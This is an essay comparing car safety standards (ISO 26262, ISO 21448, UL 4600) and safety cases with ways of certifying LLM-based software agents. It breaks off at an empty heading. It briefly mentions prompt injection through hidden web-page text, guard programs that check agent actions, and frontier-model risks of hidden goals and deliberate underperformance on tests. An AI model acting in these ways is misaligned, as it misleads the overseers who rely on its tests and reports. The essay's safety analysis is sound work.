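# Self-driving car safety standards (UL 4600 and ISO 21448) as models for certifying software agents

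## Two safety standards for self-driving cars, and what a software agent is

UL 4600 and ISO 21448 are safety standards for self-driving vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards organisation, publishes UL 4600, which calls for the manufacturer to provide a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 21448, which covers harm from a vehicle whose parts all work as built. Both add to an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers harm from breakdowns and defects.

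A software agent is a language model in a program that lets it plan, call tools and act on other computer systems over many steps. Companies already use agents to answer customers and write code. It is hard to judge whether an agent is fit for release because it acts without a person checking every step, in surroundings its maker does not control, and much of its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Car engineers faced the same difficulty some years earlier, and the car standards contain worked-out answers to it. This makes the standards a possible model for certifying agents, though some of the answers depend on facts about roads and vehicles that have no obvious counterpart in software.

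### Functional safety under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 dates from 2011, and its current edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), applies to the electrical and electronic systems of all road vehicles except mopeds. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, shows how the standard's definitions build on one another. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means physical injury or damage to people. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and behaviour malfunctions when a system fails or departs from its design intent. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards.

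Engineers apply the chain one hazard at a time. Suppose a car's power steering can lock. The engineer pairs this hazard with a situation, such as driving on a motorway, and rates the resulting event on three scales: how badly it could injure someone (0 to 3), how often the situation arises (0 to 4), and how hard it would be for a typical driver to prevent the injury (0 to 3). The top rating on all three gives the strictest of four integrity levels, called D. Each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, from D to C, then B, then A. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. An uncontrollable and possibly fatal event that can happen only in very rare conditions is therefore rated A. The level determines how strict the requirements are for designing and testing the part.

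This method assumes that the steering is safe when it does exactly what its designers intended. Koopman and Widen describe the assumption as implicit in ISO 26262, though ISO had stated it explicitly two years before their paper. The introduction to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), says that the older standard "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". The assumption causes little trouble for an airbag or a stability control system, because engineers know what such a device should do and have well-tried methods for checking it. ISO 21448 leaves these devices out of its scope for that reason.

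### What the driver used to do

The assumption also held because a person sat at the wheel. Koopman and Widen list four jobs carmakers had always left to the driver. The driver copes with objects and events that no designer foresaw, and keeps the car within its limits, for instance by not setting out in a storm. The driver also cooperates with other road users, including fire crews who need the lane, and obeys the law and ordinary ethical constraints. Without a driver, the technical system has to do all four jobs, and a car can fail at any of them even when no part is broken. The rating method also works less well, because one of its three scales measures what a driver can do in time.

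Recorded incidents support this. One robotaxi hit the articulated bus it was following because it tracked the bus's front half and disregarded the rear half. In San Francisco, the fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency work, often because a car stopped and did not move, a cautious response to a situation it could not handle. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases injured a person, but they delayed emergency crews. The clearest counterexample to the assumption is a driving system that its maker programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The system worked as intended, and this behavior led to a safety recall. Koopman was the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, so he has a stake in the claim that the ISO standards leave gaps, but the incidents are documented in recalls, fire department records and press reports.

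### How the standards divide the work

ISO 21448 fills the first gap by covering functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a system's specification or limits of its technical ability that can lead to harm without any fault. Carmakers call this subject SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". ISO (2019) first issued the standard as a preliminary specification, since withdrawn. The full standard of 2022 extended the scope to every level of driving automation and added a clause on what the manufacturer does after release. The older ISO 26262 still covers faults, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks that exploit a security weakness.

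Together, the two ISO standards do not require developers to show that the separate analyses add up to a safe vehicle. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to total the risk from unrelated hazards, and Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 assumes developers can find enough of the dangerous scenarios before release. UL 4600 covers the vehicle as a whole. Work on it began after a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, a UL manager proposed the project after a talk on self-driving cars the following month, and the standard appeared on 1 April 2020.

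UL 4600 requires a safety case for an "item", which, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), includes the vehicle, infrastructure, support services and anything else on which safety depends. The standard assumes operation without human supervision. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and that manufacturers may use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to support the safety case but do not have to. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors, calls UL 4600 an umbrella framework into which the other standards fit.

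The latest edition of UL 4600 is the third, from March 2023. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes it as an extension to driverless trucks. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is also still current, but ISO began studying a working draft of its successor on 3 July 2026. The revision of ISO 26262 is further along. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on drafts of at least two of its parts on 14 October 2026. The new text will not close the gap described above, because the draft put to the vote still excludes "nominal performance", which means how well a system does its job when nothing has gone wrong with it.

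### What it can mean to certify something

People use the word "certify" for different activities. A laboratory can evaluate a product and issue a certificate for it. In March 2026 UL Solutions (2026), a commercial testing company, announced its first certificates for AI-enabled products, an energy management system and a smart-building platform, after evaluating both under a document called UL 3115. An auditor can instead examine how a company works. ISO 26262 has separate terms for the two activities. An audit examines a process against its objectives, while an assessment examines whether a characteristic of the vehicle system achieves the standard's objectives.

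UL 4600 requires an assessment of the safety case, the argument that the vehicle is safe. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told Mobility Engineering Tech. "We're standardizing the safety case." An independent assessor, who may be an employee of the manufacturer, mainly checks that the safety case is complete and that evidence supports each claim. The development team's own experts do the substantive technical review. The assessment does not lead to a special certificate, and the company does not have to tell anyone that it conforms. If a software agent were "certified" this way, a buyer would know that someone had checked the argument for gaps, but would not know how often the agent fails unless the safety case gave a figure and the company disclosed it.

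### How a software agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and repeats. The language model does the planning, but it can only take in input and produce output. Software around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns that output into actions and turns the results back into input. Further software, the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and services.

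For example, an airline passenger writes that she wants a later flight. The harness passes her message to the model with a description of the tools. The model outputs a request to look up her booking, and the harness runs the lookup and adds the record to the model's input. The next output might be a request for a flight search, and the one after that a request to change the booking. The loop ends when the model outputs a reply to the passenger and no further tool request. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance, and a different message or an unexpected search result would have produced another.

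A self-driving car also runs a loop, which ISO 21448 describes in similar terms as sensing, planning and acting. Cars and software agents differ more in their jobs than in their loops. UL 4600 assumes that a vehicle goes from one well-defined state to another and that the passenger chooses only such things as the destination. According to Reid and colleagues, general-purpose ability separates agents built on language models from cars, chess engines and other narrower systems that run loops.

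They also list ways language models are unreliable. The models make up answers, lose track of long tasks, respond differently to small changes in wording and misstate their confidence. Hardly any of these failures are malfunctions of the kind ISO 26262 was designed to catch, because no component has broken and no programmer has made an identifiable mistake. An agent's worst errors will often be the kind that ISO 21448 addresses.

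Some harnesses stop at an approval checkpoint, where a person must agree before the agent acts. That person's role is somewhat like the driver's in a conventional car. But UL 4600 does not cover how much a human supervisor reduces or adds to risk, so a safety case modeled on it could not simply count on an attentive user.

### Three example agents

How well the car standards fit depends heavily on the agent, and three invented examples cover most of the range.

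The airline agent talks to passengers and has six tools: look up a booking, search for flights, change a booking, cancel a booking, issue a refund, and transfer the conversation to a human employee. It is a domain-specific agent, meaning one with a fixed kind of task and a fixed set of tools. Only three of the tools alter a booking or move money, so the developer can list every type of change the agent can make.

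A software company uses the coding agent. Programmers give it tasks in plain language, and it edits source code, runs commands and has a password to the live database of customer records. Its field is limited to software, but the command line lets it do nearly anything its permissions allow.

The general assistant operates a user's own computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, with access to the user's email, bank and shopping accounts. It is a general-purpose agent, meaning that it takes whatever task the user gives it and has broadly applicable tools. Its developer does not know the tasks or the websites in advance.

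The vocabulary of risk has to change before it fits any of these agents. ISO 26262 defines harm as injury to people, but the agents are far more likely to lose money, delete records or expose private letters. UL 4600 uses a broader term, loss, which also covers injury to animals and damage to property and the environment. Even that list includes a wrongly refunded ticket or a leaked email only on a generous reading. Koopman and Widen expect companies that care mainly about compliance to read definitions in whichever way costs them least, so a standard for agents would have to name such losses explicitly. The rest of the chain can stay as it is, because deleting a database has a probability and a severity just as a collision does.

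The division of labour among the car standards also gives a first sorting of what can go wrong with an agent.

| Cause | In a car | In a software agent | Car standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The steering locks | A bug in the airline agent's harness issues a refund twice | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiency | The software disregards the rear half of a bus | The coding agent, told to clear out test data, deletes live records | ISO 21448 |
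| Foreseeable misuse | A driver stops watching the road while an assistance system steers | A programmer approves every command without reading it | ISO 21448, with ISO 26262 |
| Attack | An intruder exploits a weakness in the car's security | A web page contains hidden text that the general assistant takes for an instruction | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The last row fits least well. It describes a trick known as prompt injection, which works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it reads as the same kind of input. The trick requires no break-in or defect in the code. Because the problem is both a limit of the technology and a breach of security, a scheme that left it to security specialists alone would address only part of it.

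UL 4600 has no row of its own because its safety case would have to cover all four rows. A developer could plausibly attempt such a safety case today for the airline agent, which has a short list of tools and a narrow job. The coding agent has a narrow job but not a short list of tools, and the general assistant has neither. Each notion has to be considered separately to settle which parts of the car standards would work for each agent, which would need rewriting, and which would fail.

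## The safety case: an argument that a system is safe for a stated use

UL 4600 defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". According to Koopman and Widen, the definition comes from Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's safety requirements for military systems. The full definition requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", so a weak argument is not, strictly speaking, a safety case. The argument applies only to the stated application and environment. A safety case for the airline agent would cover its work on bookings through the airline's website, but not the same language model answering medical questions.

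A later edition of the defence standard, quoted in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), calls for an argument "intended to justify" that a system is "acceptably safe". This softer wording allows for arguments that fail and for some remaining risk. ISO 26262 uses "safety case" more narrowly, for an argument, based on evidence gathered during development, that a vehicle achieves functional safety, which concerns only faults.

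Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which, as Habli and colleagues recount, adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after fatal accidents at King's Cross and Clapham. Until then, companies in these industries had mostly shown safety by following detailed design rules. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal, and the company chooses how to meet it and argues that it has done so. This works better than detailed rules when the technology changes faster than anyone can rewrite them. UL chose the approach for the same reason. In 2020, the makers of self-driving cars had not settled on a set of sensors or a way of testing. Developers of software agents are in a similar position now.

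### Claims, arguments and evidence in UL 4600

The first edition of UL 4600, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case made of claims, argument and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car detects pedestrians reliably enough". Evidence is facts that others can check, such as test results or a design document. The argument explains why the evidence, or smaller claims, are enough to establish the claim. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy*, phrase the three parts as questions: "What does safe mean?", "Why do we think it's safe?" and "Where's the data?"

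Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation and Claims, Arguments, Evidence. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the ideas behind them to 1990s research that drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic. UL 4600 prescribes topics the tree has to cover, but not its shape.

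Each clause of the standard states a requirement and then lists prompt elements, which are topics the safety case must or should address. According to Mobility Engineering Tech, each prompt element is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. One highly recommended prompt is to add up the risks from all hazards, which ISO 26262 does not explicitly require. Another clause covers how a car perceives its surroundings. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which relied on a draft of the standard, the manufacturer must support the claim that perception works acceptably with at least two figures: how often the car misses real objects, and how often it detects objects that are not there. The manufacturer may add other measures and decides how to run the tests.

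The lists also include pitfalls, which are mistakes a developer could easily make. Koopman described the full lists to Mobility Engineering Tech as "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider". The items range from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. A developer may skip items that do not apply to its vehicle, but UL also expects developers to add items that the lists omit.

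Much of this material is specific to roads. UL wrote in 2020 that many of the prompts would suit other autonomous systems, but it had not tried to separate those from the rest. Deborah Prince, who managed the project at UL, told the Center for Auto Safety that the standard could apply to a robot, and that the committee took its examples and pitfalls from vehicles because it expected vehicles to pose the biggest hazard. UL expected later standards to tailor UL 4600 to particular products. A standard for software agents could therefore keep the clause-and-prompt format but would need mostly new lists. A prompt for the airline agent might concern passengers who paste text from other websites into the chat. A pitfall might be assuming that passengers write as clearly as the company's testers.

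### What the safety case has to cover

Under UL 4600, the item includes outside services, and a manufacturer may define a team of vehicles as one item. For the airline agent, the item would include the language model, the harness, the six tools, the booking database, the payment service and the employees who take over difficult conversations. The model would often come from another company, which could change it without the airline's agreement.

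Aviation regulators draw the boundary in a similar way. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that the American regulator certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and approves software only as part of a particular aircraft, because hazards lie in a system's surroundings. A language model, for example, can lose a customer's money only if it is connected to something like a refund tool. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that complex systems can fail because the boundary was drawn too tightly around the equipment or the algorithm. UL 4600's notion of the item protects against that mistake and applies to agents almost unchanged.

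The scope clause of UL 4600 covers foreseeable misuse and abuse, the work of maintenance staff, and the car's interactions with pedestrians. It excludes human supervision and most of information security. UL 4600 requires a security plan and includes some prompts on threats specific to autonomous vehicles, but leaves the details to others. Physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, are in scope. Prompt injection resembles an attack on a sensor in that the attacker works through what the system perceives. An agent standard that copied the clause unchanged would probably lead to disputes about whether prompt injection is in scope. It would do better to explicitly include prompt injection in the safety case.

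UL 4600 also lets the manufacturer largely decide what "safe" means. According to Koopman and Widen, an item is safe under UL 4600 if its risk, after all precautions, is acceptable as the safety case defines it. Acceptable means sufficient to achieve the overall level of risk determined in the safety case. The manufacturer therefore chooses how safe the item must be and then argues that it has met that standard. The head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit said his company's main claim was that its vehicles were "sufficiently safe to be on public roads", which depends almost entirely on how "sufficiently" is defined. An airline could define safety as keeping refund errors within a budget and leave out privacy. The prompts and the assessor would make such a definition somewhat harder to defend, but UL sets no level of risk that would overrule it.

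### A safety case for the airline agent

An example with invented figures shows how the parts fit together. The airline's top claim is that its agent is acceptably safe for changing, cancelling and refunding bookings at the request of passengers logged in to its website. The airline defines "acceptably safe" to mean that, per thousand requests, the agent's mistakes cost passengers and the airline no more than those of human staff doing the same work. Three sub-claims support the top claim.

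| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read and alter only the booking of the passenger in the chat | The harness supplies the booking number to every tool, so nothing the model outputs can reach another booking | A review of the harness's code, and 500 attempts by testers to reach another booking, all of which failed |
| The agent rarely takes a wrong action on that booking | Past requests resemble future ones, so the error rate in tests should hold in service | A rerun of 2,000 past requests on a copy of the database, with 6 wrong actions by the agent against 8 by the staff who first handled them |
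| Staff reverse most wrong actions before anyone loses money | Refunds wait a day, and a clerk compares each action with the chat | A trial in which clerks found 47 of 50 planted errors |

The step from the three sub-claims to the top claim is itself an argument, and it can fail even if all three sub-claims are true. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing down the conditions such a step depends on as separate side-claims. One side-claim here is that the agent's average mistake costs no more than a staff member's. Another is that the three sub-claims cover every way the agent can cause a loss.

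A reviewer could rebut the second side-claim with a case in which the agent tells a passenger that the airline refunds any ticket within a week of purchase. The airline has no such rule, but the passenger believes the agent, buys a non-refundable ticket for $900 and loses the money. The agent uses no tool, so the limits on its tools do not help, and the clerk has no action to check. All three sub-claims remain true, but the top claim may be false.

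Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt of this kind a defeater and require the developer to refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The airline could restrict the agent to quoting approved text about refund rules, test whether it complies, and add a fourth sub-claim. It could also redefine "acceptably safe" to exclude losses from bad advice. UL 4600's definitions allow that evasion, but the exclusion would be in writing, so an assessor could question it.

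### What a safety case adds to tests, checklists and risk management

A test report on the airline agent would contain the 6 wrong actions in 2,000 requests. It would not need to explain why those requests are a good guide to new ones, even though passengers wrote them to human staff and may write differently to a machine. A safety case has to justify the step from what Bloomfield and Rushby call the measured claim, which describes the test result, to the useful claim, which describes the system in service. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) considers a collection of evidence insufficient for releasing a self-driving vehicle for much the same reason. It also finds that carmakers' public safety reports often only imply their argument. The truck developer Aurora published one that sets out the argument but does not attach the evidence.

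According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a safety case has to argue for an outcome, that the system is safe enough. It assumes the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. A checklist, by contrast, records what the developer did. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because UL 4600's prompts look very much like a checklist, and a safety argument may legitimately appeal to good development methods as well as to features of the product. Loba and colleagues propose a structure that includes both kinds of argument, with separate branches for compliance with law and conformance with standards. They designed it because UL 4600 has criteria for judging a safety case but no procedure for building one.

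A risk management system is a company's continuing work to find hazards, reduce them and keep a record. UL 4600 requires one such record, a hazard log, and accepts any reasonable method of compiling it. The safety case draws on this work and applies it to one system. Leading AI companies already have risk management policies called safety frameworks, which typically list dangerous abilities and the precautions each would trigger. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case would have to report that a company had followed its framework and also argue that following it keeps the risk acceptable.

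### Safety cases for advanced AI

In 2024, when researchers were beginning to propose safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), Buhl and colleagues divided a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They sketched one for a model open to anyone with a free account. The objective was to keep the yearly chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. They used an inability argument, that the model could not cause such an event even if someone tried to make it do so. The developer would use tests to show that the model stayed below set limits on dangerous abilities, with a margin for a year of improvements in how people used it. Past that margin, the developer would have to write a new safety case.

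The sketch was an illustration and was not presented as sound. Inability was a natural argument for the models of 2024, but Buhl and colleagues expected later systems to need arguments about safeguards. An inability argument is of little use for the three example agents. The airline agent can issue a wrong refund because issuing refunds is its job, so its developer has to argue about how often that happens and what limits the damage.

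AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, started a research programme on safety cases in the same year. Its plan quotes the definition of a safety case in Defence Standard 00-56, which is also the source of UL 4600's definition. The institute proposed to write sketches, which are detailed guesses at parts of a future argument, for models more advanced than any that then existed. It wanted evidence against safety as well as for it, including attempts by a test team to break the precautions. A failed attack is reassuring only if the attackers were skilled and motivated, so the safety case must also argue that they were.

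In the institute's later paper *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet produce "full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI. Unsolved problems included how to word the top claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, how far test results apply outside the test, and whether future models might deliberately underperform when tested. They still saw a use for incomplete cases inside companies, for instance when a team has to decide whether a newly published way to get around a model's restrictions calls for new safeguards.

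Habli and colleagues at the University of York drew on established safety engineering to develop the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which combines four smaller arguments. One covers trade-offs between safety and other values such as privacy and fairness. Another covers the whole system in its setting, including human oversight. The other two cover AI models, one for single-purpose models and one for general-purpose models. This division suits software agents well because each company can argue about what it knows and controls. The company that trained the airline agent's model could supply the general-purpose argument, with its test results, and the airline could supply the argument about tools, permissions and staff.

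The York group has also criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most work on frontier AI covers only whether a finished model is safe to release. In established industries, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made sound decisions throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only part of the evidence. They also criticise how the cases are constructed. For example, one published template goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

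They also question the focus on catastrophe, asking whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the harm reaches billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. This matters for ordinary agents because nearly everything that can go wrong with the airline agent would cause far less harm than that.

Feakins and colleagues then build their own safety case, whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim, they consider two hazardous events. The model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could appear to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the case sets out controls during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, for example, the developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse,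 adds a further safeguard because that training is imperfect, and records who accepts the remaining risk. The evidence comes from published research by many groups, not from tests of a single system, so the case study shows how to structure the argument but not whether anyone could support it with evidence good enough to approve a real model.

For *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted their findings into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. From these they built reusable templates and four patterns for recurring problems. One pattern is for systems whose answers nobody can mark right or wrong with certainty. It is used to argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces, as the airline does by comparing its agent with its own staff. Lee and colleagues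 acknowledge that this argument is weak if nobody ever established that the older arrangement was safe. Another pattern is for systems that keep changing. The case study applies the method to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government, which is much closer to the airline agent than to a model that might help build a weapon.

None of these works takes its structure from UL 4600, but they define a safety case in the same or nearly the same way because they draw on the same British tradition. The BIG argument is closest to the standard, since it cites Koopman's work on UL 4600 and builds on earlier University of York guidance that recommends the standard as further reading. The AI literature has mostly not borrowed UL 4600's most distinctive feature, its long graded lists of things to consider. These lists help a developer identify hazards they have not thought of, while the argument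 forms that Lee and colleagues supply help a developer who already knows the hazards.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study by York and Jaguar Land Rover, applies car safety standards directly to language models that help control cars. It uses ISO 21448 and a newer document on AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, but not UL 4600. The researchers wrote a safety argument for Talk2Drive, an open-source project, to expose where existing solutions fall short. They found problems with delay, which ISO 21448 covers, and with alignment, which is whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. A safety case can thus be worth attempting even if the conclusion is that the system is not ready.

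### Objections to safety cases

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, examined them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), when American regulators were debating the approach after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster. One of her concerns is confirmation bias. A team asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for support and read doubtful results favourably. Habli and colleagues at York reject some common criticisms, such as the belief that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but find this one credible. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, name complacency and confirmation bias as the method's main hazards.

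Their remedy is to have reviewers and developers look for flaws in the argument. Reviewers attach defeaters, or specific reasons for doubt, to any part of it, and people who disagree with the conclusion can write a counter-case for the opposite one. The developer also has to consider whether each piece of evidence would look the same if the claim were false. Passing an easy test gives little reason for confidence in an agent, because an unsafe agent would probably pass it too. These techniques help, but someone still has to think of the defeaters, and a developer's own staff may share its blind spots. UL 4600's prompts are useful because outsiders wrote them before the developer had anything to defend.

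Another objection is that safety cases turn into paperwork. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the official inquiry described a "culture of paper safety". According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Defenders reply that such documents were safety cases in name only. Feakins and colleagues argue that a real safety case grows out of risk management and changes whenever the risks do. This is reasonable advice, but it is a poor defence of the method if companies regularly produce safety cases in name only. UL 4600 has this risk because its list of several hundred pages encourages people to treat it as a form to fill in, and its independent assessor mainly checks completeness.

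Neither critics nor supporters of safety cases have strong evidence about whether they reduce accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases had "experienced much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this statement bold. The comparison shows little, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any system of regulation and Britain introduced safety cases there in response to a disaster. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, and note that it consists largely of reviews, interviews and accounts of individual projects. Engineers who use safety cases mostly think well of them. A fair test would compare safety cases with an alternative, such as detailed rules for a particular kind of product, but nobody has found an affordable way to run one on real projects. For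 software agents, the comparison would also be rather one-sided at present, because detailed rules depend on experience that has barely begun to accumulate.

The strongest objection to safety cases for AI concerns confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby say a safety case should establish both how safe a system is and how sure anyone can be of that. For critical aircraft software, the safety claim may be a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. Engineers can support such figures because they understand how the software works and have decades of experience with similar systems. Even so, their requirements sometimes miss hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute every modern aircraft failure to such gaps, including the Boeing 737 crashes in which the design did not cope with one faulty sensor. They know of no accident caused by software that failed to meet its safety requirements.

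A safety case is harder to make for a language model, for two reasons. Nobody can yet explain the model's behaviour in enough detail to predict it, so developers rely on testing it from outside, which in Bloomfield and Rushby's view gives very low confidence. The developer of a general-purpose model also does not know where people will use it, and so cannot write a full set of requirements. A neat argument could hide how weak the evidence is. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. This addresses the complaint about priorities but does not strengthen the evidence.

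Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying less on the model. A separate, much simpler program, which they call a guard, checks each action before it takes effect, and engineers can examine the guard by conventional methods. The airline agent's guard could block any refund larger than the ticket price and any second refund on the same ticket. The safety case could then justify high confidence in a limit on the loss from each ticket, even if confidence in the model's judgement is low. The coding agent's guard could block commands that delete live customer records. The general assistant is much harder to protect, because its guard would have to determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent or purchase made, which is nearly as difficult as the assistant's own task.

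## Functional insufficiency: harm without any malfunction

A safety case has to cover every way a system can cause harm, even without a fault. ISO 21448 contains the car industry's method for finding harms that occur without a fault. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, either in what the designers intended the system to do or in how they built it.

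### The causal chain

ISO (2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard, although nothing in the car is faulty.

The mistake comes from a functional insufficiency, which can take two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. For example, the requirements for the brake might cover signs beside a straight road but not signs that face the driver on a bend. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as a camera system's inability to tell some signs from the back of a lorry. Engineers address the first by rewriting the requirements, and the second with better hardware, better training data or a second sensor.

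An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates the system's reaction. In this case, the condition is whatever makes this sign look like a vehicle, perhaps its size, its angle and a low sun combined. The same car may pass thousands of other signs without braking.

The reaction is hazardous behaviour, in this case hard braking on a clear road. People get hurt only if another factor is present, such as a lorry close behind whose driver cannot stop in time. ISO 21448 treats the braking as the source of the harm, and the lorry and its driver's failure to stop as contributing factors. The manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss the problem by pointing out that the lorry was too close.

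The chain also applies to parts of the car. Suppose the car brakes only when the camera and the radar both report a vehicle. If the sign misleads only the camera, the car drives on. It brakes wrongly only if the sign misleads both sensors, which ISO calls a multiple-point functional insufficiency. A single-point insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour.

Braking for a sign could be called a malfunction, because ISO 26262 counts a departure from the design intent as a malfunction and nobody intended the car to do this. ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, meaning faults in the design rather than in a worn or damaged part, but it keeps the two separate because they need different measures. An engineer fixes a fault by comparing a part with its specification and making it match again. The emergency brake already matches its specification,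 so this fix doesn't apply. ISO also defines intended behaviour as what the developer considers normal given the technology's inherent limits, so a camera system that misreads one sign in a million may be behaving as intended.

### The four areas and the process that shrinks them

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO numbered the resulting areas in its 2019 preliminary specification.

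| Area | Scenarios | Example for the emergency brake | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Ordinary signs that the car ignores in tests | Keep or enlarge |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A sign on a bend that makes the car brake in tests | Shrink by technical measures to an acceptable level |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A trailer parked by the road with a life-size picture of a car on it, which nobody has thought of | Shrink as far as an acceptable effort allows |
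| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Untested signs that the car would ignore | None |

Under ISO 21448, the team first describes the function and its known limits. It then identifies hazards and judges how serious they are, without yet considering causes. Hard braking on a clear road, for example, is dangerous whether a sign, a shadow or a plastic bag sets it off. The team looks for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions behind a hazard only if the hazard could lead to harm.

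When the risk is too high, the team improves the system (for instance by adding the radar check), restricts the function (perhaps by limiting how hard the car brakes on the camera's evidence alone), hands authority back to the driver, or takes measures against misuse. It then tests the known scenarios and searches for unknown ones through long test drives, simulation and experiments. If a test car brakes for the picture on the trailer, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1. The team repeats the cycle until it can argue that areas 2 and 3 are small enough. After release, it watches for incidents that reveal scenarios it missed.

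Nobody can measure area 3 directly, which is the main weakness of the method. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) points out that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. The paper reviews 159 articles on generating test scenarios for automated driving and concludes that the existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements. Complete coverage of the real world is infeasible in any case. A developer can therefore only argue that area 3 is small, and someone has to judge that argument.

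The tools for searching area 3 have improved since then. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system in which one language model writes scenarios and a second criticises them. A simulator runs the scenarios, and the scores guide the next round. The system produced more rare and hazardous cases than the baseline techniques. Such a search can show that area 3 was larger than the developer believed, without proving that it is now empty.

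The revision of ISO 21448 is at an early stage. ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision on 14 October 2025, and *Road vehicles*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, lists the same day as the start of the project. The text is still a working draft, so committee drafts and a public ballot are yet to come. Its registered scope is identical to that of the 2022 edition, which covers only road vehicles and excludes cybersecurity threats. The committee may change the scope, but so far there is no sign that the new edition will be easier to apply to software agents.

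### The same chain in a software agent

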